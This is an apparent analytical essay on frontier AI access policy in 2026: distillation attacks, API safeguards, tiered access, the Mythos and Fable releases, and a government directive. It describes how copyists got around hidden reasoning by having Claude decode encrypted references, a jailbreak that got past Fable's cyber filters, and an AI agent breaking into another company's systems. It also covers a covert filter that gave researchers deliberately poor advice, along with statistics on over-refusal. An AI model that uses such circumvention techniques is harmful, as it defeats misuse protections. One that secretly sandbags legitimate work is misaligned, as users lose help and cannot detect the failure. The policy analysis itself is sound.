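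Anthropic's main example is Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Anthropic has warned that the resulting model, GLM-5.3, rivals Claude Mythos at hacking.

A lab that trains a model entirely by itself can also release it without safeguards, so the extra danger from distillation is that a model without safeguards arrives sooner. If Zhipu would have reached the same level a month later, limiting access to American models would give defenders an extra month to repair their software. The safety argument for limiting access is much stronger if Zhipu would have needed two years, but the accusations don't show which is closer to the truth.

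### Whether keeping the model stops the leak

*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) argues that the surest way to stop copying is to deny access to anyone who might copy. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public.

However, a lab that refuses to supply other firms but sells its own chatbot still gives out answers, which a competitor can collect by buying subscriptions under false names. Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave biology researchers covert access to Claude, and within weeks the platform's operator was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Refusing to supply other firms would remove one source of leaks, the applications and routing services that record and sell their users' sessions.

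Suppose that, in the earlier example of a lab with ten possible customers, copying turns the lab's wide lead into a narrow one after a year. If the lab builds six products and sells to the other four firms, it earns $1,140 million in the first year and $276 million in the second, or $1,416 million in total. If it could keep its wide lead for both years by using the model only in its six products, it would earn $1,800 million, and fear of copying would justify turning customers away. But if competitors could copy the model just as quickly through those products, the lab would earn only $1,080 million.

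To prevent competitors from copying a model through its answers, a lab would have to use the model only internally or sell products that reveal very little. A scanner that reports the location of a software fault gives a competitor far less to learn from than a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release as of August. Withholding a model prevents competitors from collecting its answers, but it also prevents everyone else outside the lab from using it.

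Keeping a model internal doesn't fully protect it. According to the risk report, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as other ways of copying a model are closed off, and Anthropic's security isn't designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Mistakes can also let outsiders in. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's systems that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

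One lab's restrictions also achieve less when other strong models are on sale. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then produced a rival to Mythos without any known attempt to copy Mythos.

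### Smaller measures and what they cost honest customers

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted reference that lets Anthropic's systems find the full version later. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into text. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't change the instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning, because attackers often edited them to make Claude reveal it. On Fable 5, Anthropic also began using a smaller model to paraphrase the notes that Claude writes between the steps of an agent's work.

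In October Anthropic said that its new defences had cut the data copyists collected by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure is an early estimate by the company and excludes copyists it hasn't detected. A large campaign could also still succeed after such a cut. If Alibaba kept the equivalent of 1% of its 151 million exchanges, it would have about 1.5 million, or 30,000 transcripts at fifty exchanges each. That is three times the number Anthropic uses to define a successful attack. According to 龙, a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely was basically impossible.

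Hidden reasoning makes it harder to change supplier, as *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* explains, and it keeps honest developers from finding out why an agent made a mistake. Filters can also block legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false alarms at under 0.1%, but says that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests that it blocks. If the rate were 0.1% for each request and errors were independent, about one in twenty fifty-call jobs would have a false alarm. Anthropic's policy was gentler when Fable 5 launched. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the company's promise to have the weaker Opus 4.8 answer requests flagged as distillation and to tell users.

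Account checks burden customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those programmes most often. It can also require identity documents or other proof from accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country. A student or small company may find these checks harder to satisfy than a large customer with a contract and an account manager.

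Bans on training competing models mainly restrain companies that intend to obey them, since a lab using stolen payment cards has already ignored the contract. A software firm that has paid for a million of Claude's answers and wants to train a small, cheap model on them needs Anthropic's approval if that model would compete with Claude.

Anthropic also restricts customers by region and ownership. Under the version of its policy in force since 12 November 2026, a company can't use Claude if it is located, headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region. It also can't use Claude if people or organisations from such a region control it or own a majority of it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A Singapore software firm with a 60% Chinese owner therefore can't use Claude, even if it has never copied anything. If the Chinese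 owner held only 40%, the firm could use Claude unless that owner controlled it in some other way.

Anthropic, which had already excluded Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in February, calls the new wording a clarification. The rule gives Anthropic a clear reason to close an account once it knows who is behind it, but doesn't help it identify the owner of an account under a false name. Most accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. OpenAI has instead begun requiring approval for gateways that give users direct access to its models.

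### The case for letting copies spread

Distillation can bring useful abilities to people who can't use a frontier lab's service. *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation*, from the University of Virginia, describes a distilled model that summarises scientific papers on a single consumer graphics chip without an internet connection. A government agency could use it on documents it isn't allowed to send to an outside company. Advocates of open-source software argue that open models, including those distilled from Claude, help developers defend themselves against cyberattacks.

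Copies can also limit the labs' market power. They give a downstream firm an alternative if its supplier raises prices or cuts it off, and they make it harder for one lab to profit from withholding its best model. This benefit is largest when customers can run the copy themselves, but then nobody can enforce safeguards on it.

Copying reduces the reward for training a better model, and a lab that expects to lose its lead within months may keep its next model off the market. Copying hadn't stopped Anthropic's sales by the autumn of 2026, however, and its revenue kept growing through the months of the largest copying campaigns it has reported. Labs could also sell permission to distil their models for particular uses, such as summarising papers. Customers would get cheaper models without using fake accounts, and the lab could require safeguards in return.

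## Keeping safeguards in force when other firms run the product

A copy trained on a model's answers lacks the filters and monitoring that protect the original. Those safeguards still apply when a firm buys access through an API, because the lab runs the model and can check every request. But the lab doesn't run the firm's product and may know nothing about the person using it. Some safeguards therefore work as well through another firm's product as through the lab's own, while others depend on what the firm knows and does.

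### Who controls each layer

OpenAI separates the protections it trains into a model from those that depend on the systems and people around it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the company's rules for resellers. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and what it learns stays in the weights. The surrounding systems include filters called classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers during a conversation and block the dangerous ones.

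A filter can also read the model's internal activity. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that does this on every request to Claude Opus 5 and sends anything suspicious for a further check. A downstream firm couldn't build such a probe itself, because the API gives it only the model's text.

| Layer | In the lab's own product | In a product built on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The lab | The lab |
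| Filters on requests and answers | The lab | The lab, and the firm if it adds its own |
| Account checks | The lab checks the user | The lab checks the firm, and the firm checks its users |
| Usage logs | The lab | The firm, and the lab unless their contract rules it out |
| Rules for the particular job | The lab | The firm, within the lab's usage policy |
| Suspension | The lab can suspend a user | The lab can suspend the firm and sometimes a single user, and the firm can suspend its own users |

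A lab can write rules for its customers' products that only the customers can carry out. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid firms from offering tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as credit, housing and medicine without human review. If a lender uses a model to assess loan applications, OpenAI can use filters to check the model's recommendation, but it can't tell whether a loan officer read the recommendation before the lender rejected the applicant.

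### What the lab can't see

Suppose someone asks how a known flaw in a water company's pump software works. In its own app, the lab may have that person's earlier conversations, uploaded files and payment details. These might suggest that the person is an engineer who has maintained the pumps for months, or that they opened the account yesterday and have already asked about three other water companies. If the question comes through another firm's product, the lab sees only the firm's API key and whatever text the firm sends. The firm may know far more about the person. For example, a firm that sells maintenance software to utilities probably has a contract with the engineer's employer.

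Labs don't always know much about their own users either. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off its newest models, the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Gateways are harder to monitor than ordinary applications. Users of a contract-review product have little reason to ask about malware, so a run of such requests stands out. A gateway's users could be using the model for anything, and thousands of them may share one API key.

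OpenAI's partial remedy is the safety identifier, a code that a business customer attaches to each user's requests. According to Huxiu, it lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI can then link requests from one user of a product, but it can't tell from the code whether that person also uses another firm's product.

Identifiers also affect who loses access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if a customer doesn't supply them, the whole organisation can lose access to certain models because of suspicious activity. If the customer does supply them, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. A software firm that has 5,000 users and supplies no identifiers could therefore lose access to those models for all of them because of one user's activity.

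Logs let a lab look for patterns that no single request would reveal, but many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their confidential material. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic made 30 days' retention compulsory for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI allows some organisations to have no data retained, but adds checks that can block individual requests. In August 2026 it introduced Private Safety Processing, which The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes as a way to detect misuse without exposing customers' data.

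### How Fable hands requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass some requests to a less capable Opus model. The filters cover requests for help with cyberattacks, distillation attempts, and a large share of biology questions whose answers could be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. They also cover a few tasks in building frontier models, which Anthropic at first handled differently.

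According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude's apps rerun a blocked request on Opus, tell the user about the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Opus 4.8 was the original substitute, but Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for biology and chemistry.

The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A lawyer working on a chemical-injury case could trigger the biology filter by uploading a toxicology report. If the lawyer is using another firm's product, that firm has to explain a filtering decision it didn't make.

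According to Forrester, Anthropic says the fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions. The rate is much higher for some customers. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology or drug development, and tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect frequent fallbacks. In biology, it charges for both the blocked request and the Opus answer. A start-up that sells drug-design software might do better to buy Opus directly.

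Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Suppose, for illustration, that customers send a million requests, of which 200 are harmful. A filter with a narrow margin catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, so it stops 180 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. A filter with a wider margin catches 99% and wrongly blocks 1%, so it stops 18 more harmful requests but also blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones.

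Fable's early users noticed how easily its safeguards were triggered. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Goldman reports. Anthropic has since eased some of the limits. Opus 5, released later, hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5.

### OpenAI's checks in Codex and in the API

An attacker and a defender may ask the same question about a software flaw, so a filter that reads only the question will sometimes block the defender or let the attacker through. OpenAI also reviews people and organisations, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, before giving them access to its more capable cybersecurity models.

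Each approval covers only a particular person or service, workspace or API project, model and product. A security team approved to use a model in Codex therefore can't assume that it may use the same model through the API. The programme has at least two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and approval for Blue doesn't carry over to Red's specialist models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must also list the internet addresses its requests will come from.

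OpenAI applies different cybersecurity safeguards in the API and in Codex. In the API, it monitors traffic for suspicious activity and can suspend access when that activity passes a set threshold. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. Codex also has a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach on a computer or network.

A firm that builds its own security agent on the API has to supply much of that containment itself. OpenAI tells such firms to check each action against the work their client has authorised before the agent carries it out. It also tells them to get a person's approval for risky or unclear actions, keep logs, and block actions when nobody is available to review them. A small start-up could do this badly, but a specialist could do it better than OpenAI because it knows exactly which machines its client has asked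 it to test.

These controls matter more as models improve. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the Astra model the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Limiting such an agent's actions is therefore as important as limiting the text it can write.

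### Approval for gateways

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a rule that services must get its approval before letting other people use its models directly. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 20 November. An ordinary application doesn't need approval just because one of OpenAI's models powers its features.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved services must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate their enforcement. Huxiu takes coordination to mean that a user banned from one gateway would lose access through the others. If so, the rule would help with a problem that safety identifiers don't solve, though OpenAI has given few details of how it would work.

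OpenAI used to supervise its customers' products much more closely. Until October 2022 developers had to wait for its approval, and until November they had to register their applications. After that, OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring. The new rule brings back prior approval only for services whose users OpenAI has the most trouble telling apart.

Some services will be hard to classify. A coding tool that lets programmers choose among 20 models has features of its own, but direct access to the models may be a large part of what its customers pay for. OpenAI's exemption doesn't settle that case, because OpenAI says only that using a model to power an application's features doesn't by itself trigger the rule.

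OpenRouter, one of the largest gateways, offers more than 300 models at their makers' prices and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add money to their accounts. Another gateway, b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026, lets people log in with blockchain accounts and pay anonymously. It had more than 2 million users by early July. Huxiu expects b.ai to have to change its service substantially or stop offering OpenAI's models, because misuse by anonymous customers would be hard to investigate.

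Users may not get the model they paid for. Huxiu cites *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit that compared unofficial resellers with the makers' own APIs. Performance differed by as much as 47%, safety behaviour was unpredictable, and almost 46% of tests to identify the model failed. Another paper, *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free resellers and found that nine inserted malicious code into answers. These results concern unofficial sellers, so they are weak evidence about established gateways such as OpenRouter.

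The rule may also protect OpenAI's revenue, since some resellers draw on pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. Requiring approval could help large gateways too, because small competitors may struggle to meet OpenAI's requirements. But a seller using stolen accounts is unlikely to apply for approval, so OpenAI still has to find those accounts itself. The rule will mainly affect legitimate gateways, where it can make someone responsible for investigating misuse.

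### Whether the lab's own products escape the limits

Anthropic applies the same automatic switching to Fable in most of its own products as it does when other firms run the model. It lists eight places where the switching applies, including Claude Code, Cowork and Claude for Microsoft 365. A programmer who asks Claude Code for help with an attack should run into the same filters as one who uses a competing tool built on Fable. Some customers complain that labs weaken the model they sell but not the one in their own applications, a difference that 龙 pointed out, but for Fable the complaint is wrong about most of Anthropic's own products.

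The competing tool's maker has more work to do, because API customers must set up the switch themselves. Until they do, the API marks the response to a blocked request as technically successful and separately notes why the model stopped. Software that checks only for technical errors could treat the refusal as a finished answer. A competent firm can fix this once, and it has little effect on what the model can do.

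The complaint is more convincing in cybersecurity. Anthropic's code-scanning service runs on the less restricted Mythos 5. A start-up that builds a competing scanner on Fable will have many of its requests passed to Opus. Anthropic can defend the difference on safety grounds, because it controls what its scanner examines and reports. But its own product still runs on a better model than most competitors can buy. A start-up could compete on equal terms only if Anthropic approved it for Mythos and let it build a similar product.

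### The protest over researchers' access

When Fable came out, researchers protested against Anthropic's hidden limit on help with frontier AI development. One of them was Nathan Lambert, who had most recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2. He complained of having "my access to the cutting edge models for my work rug pulled" and called Anthropic "anti-science", Goldman reports.

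Anthropic had left Lambert's account open and restricted only some kinds of AI research. Willison (2026) quotes three examples of restricted work from Fable's system card: pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. A researcher could still ask Fable to analyse survey data or write an ordinary program. But the three examples cover much of the job of someone who trains large models.

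Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic therefore doesn't show that it was minor for the people it affected. If frontier AI developers sent 0.1% of all requests, and every restricted request came from them, the limit would affect 30% of their requests. They also couldn't tell which requests were affected, so a researcher testing a new training method might have blamed the method for a failure caused by Fable's deliberately poor advice.

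*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb1, reposts a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limit. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it would have needed more time to make one robust. With an invisible safeguard, it could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and block fewer harmless requests. These reasons don't justify the choice, because even a narrow filter makes mistakes, and people can't report mistakes they don't know about.

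When Anthropic backed down and agreed to make the limits visible, it also promised API customers a reason for each refusal. It warned that harmless requests might now trigger the filters more often. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

Lambert and the other critics won disclosure but not full access. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists training infrastructure and chip design among the restricted subjects, but researchers can now take a refused question to another lab's model.

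Critics disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that restricting these abilities to a few companies would slow scientific progress, including AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse of Anthropic's rule, suggesting that the leading lab stop using its best model for frontier research while everyone else keeps access, so that the frontier doesn't advance (Fortune, 2026). The frontier could still advance if another lab used the model to build a better one, and that lab might have weaker safeguards. But Howard was right that Anthropic's rule slows only the people outside Anthropic.

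### One company in control, or several

Anthropic's repair of Fable in June is good evidence for central control. Within three days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from discussing. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, so the immediate danger was small. By 30 June it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Downstream firms didn't have to install anything, because Anthropic had changed the service they were already using. The new filter also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, and the firms' users had no say in that tradeoff.

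A lab can make this kind of correction only if it runs the model or controls the service that runs it. It can therefore also correct a model that it supplies through an API, which reduces the benefit of confining the model to its own products. However, its own products may get changes sooner. Anthropic updated Fable's biology filter on 6 August first in its apps and on its own developer platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services to follow.

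Amazon's discovery also supports wider access, because people outside Anthropic found the fault. But a lab can get outside testing without a general release. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. US government researchers tested Fable's filters before and after the June repair. Such testers can see more than ordinary customers, but they are too few to try everything that millions of users will. Anthropic evidently wanted more people looking, because it also opened a programme for outside security researchers to report ways around Fable's filters. Wider access also gives attackers more chances, so the benefit depends on the lab hearing about faults and fixing them quickly.

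Keeping a model inside a lab doesn't make it safe. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Refusing to supply other firms would not have prevented this kind of failure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools.

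Downstream firms can also notice harms that a lab would miss. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that provide models from those that deploy them in particular settings, as EU law does. Its example is speech recognition, which makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A lab can measure the error rate, but the harm depends on how people use the output. If a court puts a faulty transcript into the official record, it could affect the outcome of a case. The company supplying the court can find out whether anyone checks the transcripts and which speakers the errors affect. Raman and colleagues therefore want deployers to test their systems in use, and providers to disclose whom they supply.

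People can also hold the court's supplier responsible. It chose the model, designed the product and signed a contract with the court, so it can't reasonably blame the lab for every error. But the supplier might say that the model misheard a witness, and the lab might answer that the supplier should have required a person to check the recording. Their contracts need to specify who tests the product, who keeps the records and who pays for mistakes. Even then, a start-up with ten employees may not be able to pay what it promised.

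## When the lab or the government chooses the customers

A lab that doubts whether every customer can run a powerful model safely can supply it to the customers it trusts and offer everyone else a weaker model, or the same model behind stricter filters. This is usually called tiered access. More firms get the technology than if the lab used it only in its own products, but somebody has to decide which ones. Anthropic made that choice for its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. By the end of June, the US government was influencing who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

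### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. The model can do many kinds of work, but the company was worried about its skill at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system or damage it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some might be less careful. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before then.

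The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own code and open-source software, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and attack their own networks to find weak points. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised to publish its own account within 90 days.

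Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if 50 organisations shared them equally. After the credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic gave another $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software.

The company had already used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, provided they met its security requirements.

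Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes companies and governments around the world clamouring for such models so they could see what attackers would soon be able to do. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls Glasswing a "differential access program" limited to a few major technology companies. That description fit the launch partners, but was less accurate after the programme expanded in June.

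### How large the leap was

Restricting a model makes sense only if it can do much more harm than the models already on sale. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and assessed the model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them.

To measure the second, Epoch combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which require a model to build exploits, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a large improvement, with the clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed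 one of these, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch found that this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and because several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

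The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million to spend on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The start-up AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

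Partners' own reports differ too. Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as an elite security researcher, but said it hadn't found any new kinds of flaw. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

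The model did save people time. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said it scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Epoch suggests that part of this comes from the model's skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

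These findings support the case for restricting Mythos Preview. An attacker needs to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and the model had clearly moved ahead in exploitation. A defender without Mythos Preview could still find many flaws with an ordinary model, but would need more time to work out which ones mattered.

### The government joins in

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) put the deadline at 1 August.

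Under the framework, a lab could ask whether a model it was developing was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The lab could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with the government. The order also ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

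The 30 days were a compromise. A rejected May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies had to consult.

One week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, long before the voluntary framework was due, the government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff.

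The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company shut down both versions for every customer, but objected that it had received only verbal evidence and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release in the industry.

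Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, which in one case got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. If so, taking Fable off the market removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, so the government had reason to check its account, but it could have asked for those tests before it acted.

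Customers had almost no warning. A firm that had moved its product to Fable had to switch that evening to one of Anthropic's older models or to another lab's. Anthropic's other models remained available, presumably including Mythos Preview for those already using it. Few firms could have depended heavily on Fable, which had been on sale for only three days. The same order six months later would have done far more damage. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was also hampering defenders, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

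Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The law firm warned that AI developers and their customers would have to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. A downstream firm, for example, might have to ask a hospital which of its nurses were foreign citizens before letting them use a record-keeping program.

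| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded Glasswing, and Trump signed the order | About 200 organisations invited to use Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone for Fable 5, a few partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issued its directive | No customers for either version |
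| 26 June | The government let Mythos 5 return in part, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | About 100 US organisations for Mythos 5, a small group of partners for GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5, a day after the controls ended | Anyone for Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone |

The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were those that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 has never been on general sale, so its return restored access only for some approved customers.

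After OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6, officials asked it to begin with a few partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government who was taking part, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. OpenAI's wording is consistent with the company having chosen the partners itself, but DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes organisations that the government selected or approved. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration approved the general release before it took place in July.

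The government made its request to OpenAI without a public legal order. But two weeks earlier, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

Anthropic also made promises to get the controls on its models lifted. In his letter of 30 June ending the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Anthropic had offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and a large amount of computing power for government research. The executive order had made such cooperation voluntary, but after the directive Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to offer it.

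### Where the rules stand

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the lack of a set process for government approval of frontier models as the main lesson of June. The next public agreement was also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

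On 6 October Anthropic introduced a verification programme for security teams, with three levels of access, and began moving Glasswing's members to the level called Specialized Access. Life scientists have a separate programme. Firms can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, although Anthropic still judges the applications.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2, the latest restricted version, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Fable 5.2 also costs $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic doesn't charge approved customers extra for the restricted version, so higher prices can't be its reason for restricting it.

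On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its filters for misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. The pause will last until Anthropic is satisfied with its filters, and the company has given no date. Anthropic separately postponed training its next model by six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's disclosure but mistakenly gives six weeks as the length of the pause on releases.

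Models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, are still available. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to approved customers or use it internally. It has also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while improving monitoring. A lab that kept using a model internally without limits during such a pause would gain an advantage over every firm waiting to buy it.

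In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes competitors will copy this kind of restraint, because job candidates and sometimes customers reward companies that show it. Until competitors do, customers can buy strong models from OpenAI or Google. As a result, Anthropic's pause hurts customers less, but it also gives defenders very little extra time.

### What a head start is worth, and to whom

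Suppose Glasswing's partners could repair 500 of their 10,000 serious flaws each week. If attackers got an equally good tool after 12 weeks, 4,000 flaws would still be open. Users also have to install the repairs, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. A short head start is therefore useful mainly to organisations that can act on what they find.

Admitting more organisations speeds up repairs but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. Mythos Preview leaked in April through contractors at data-labelling companies.

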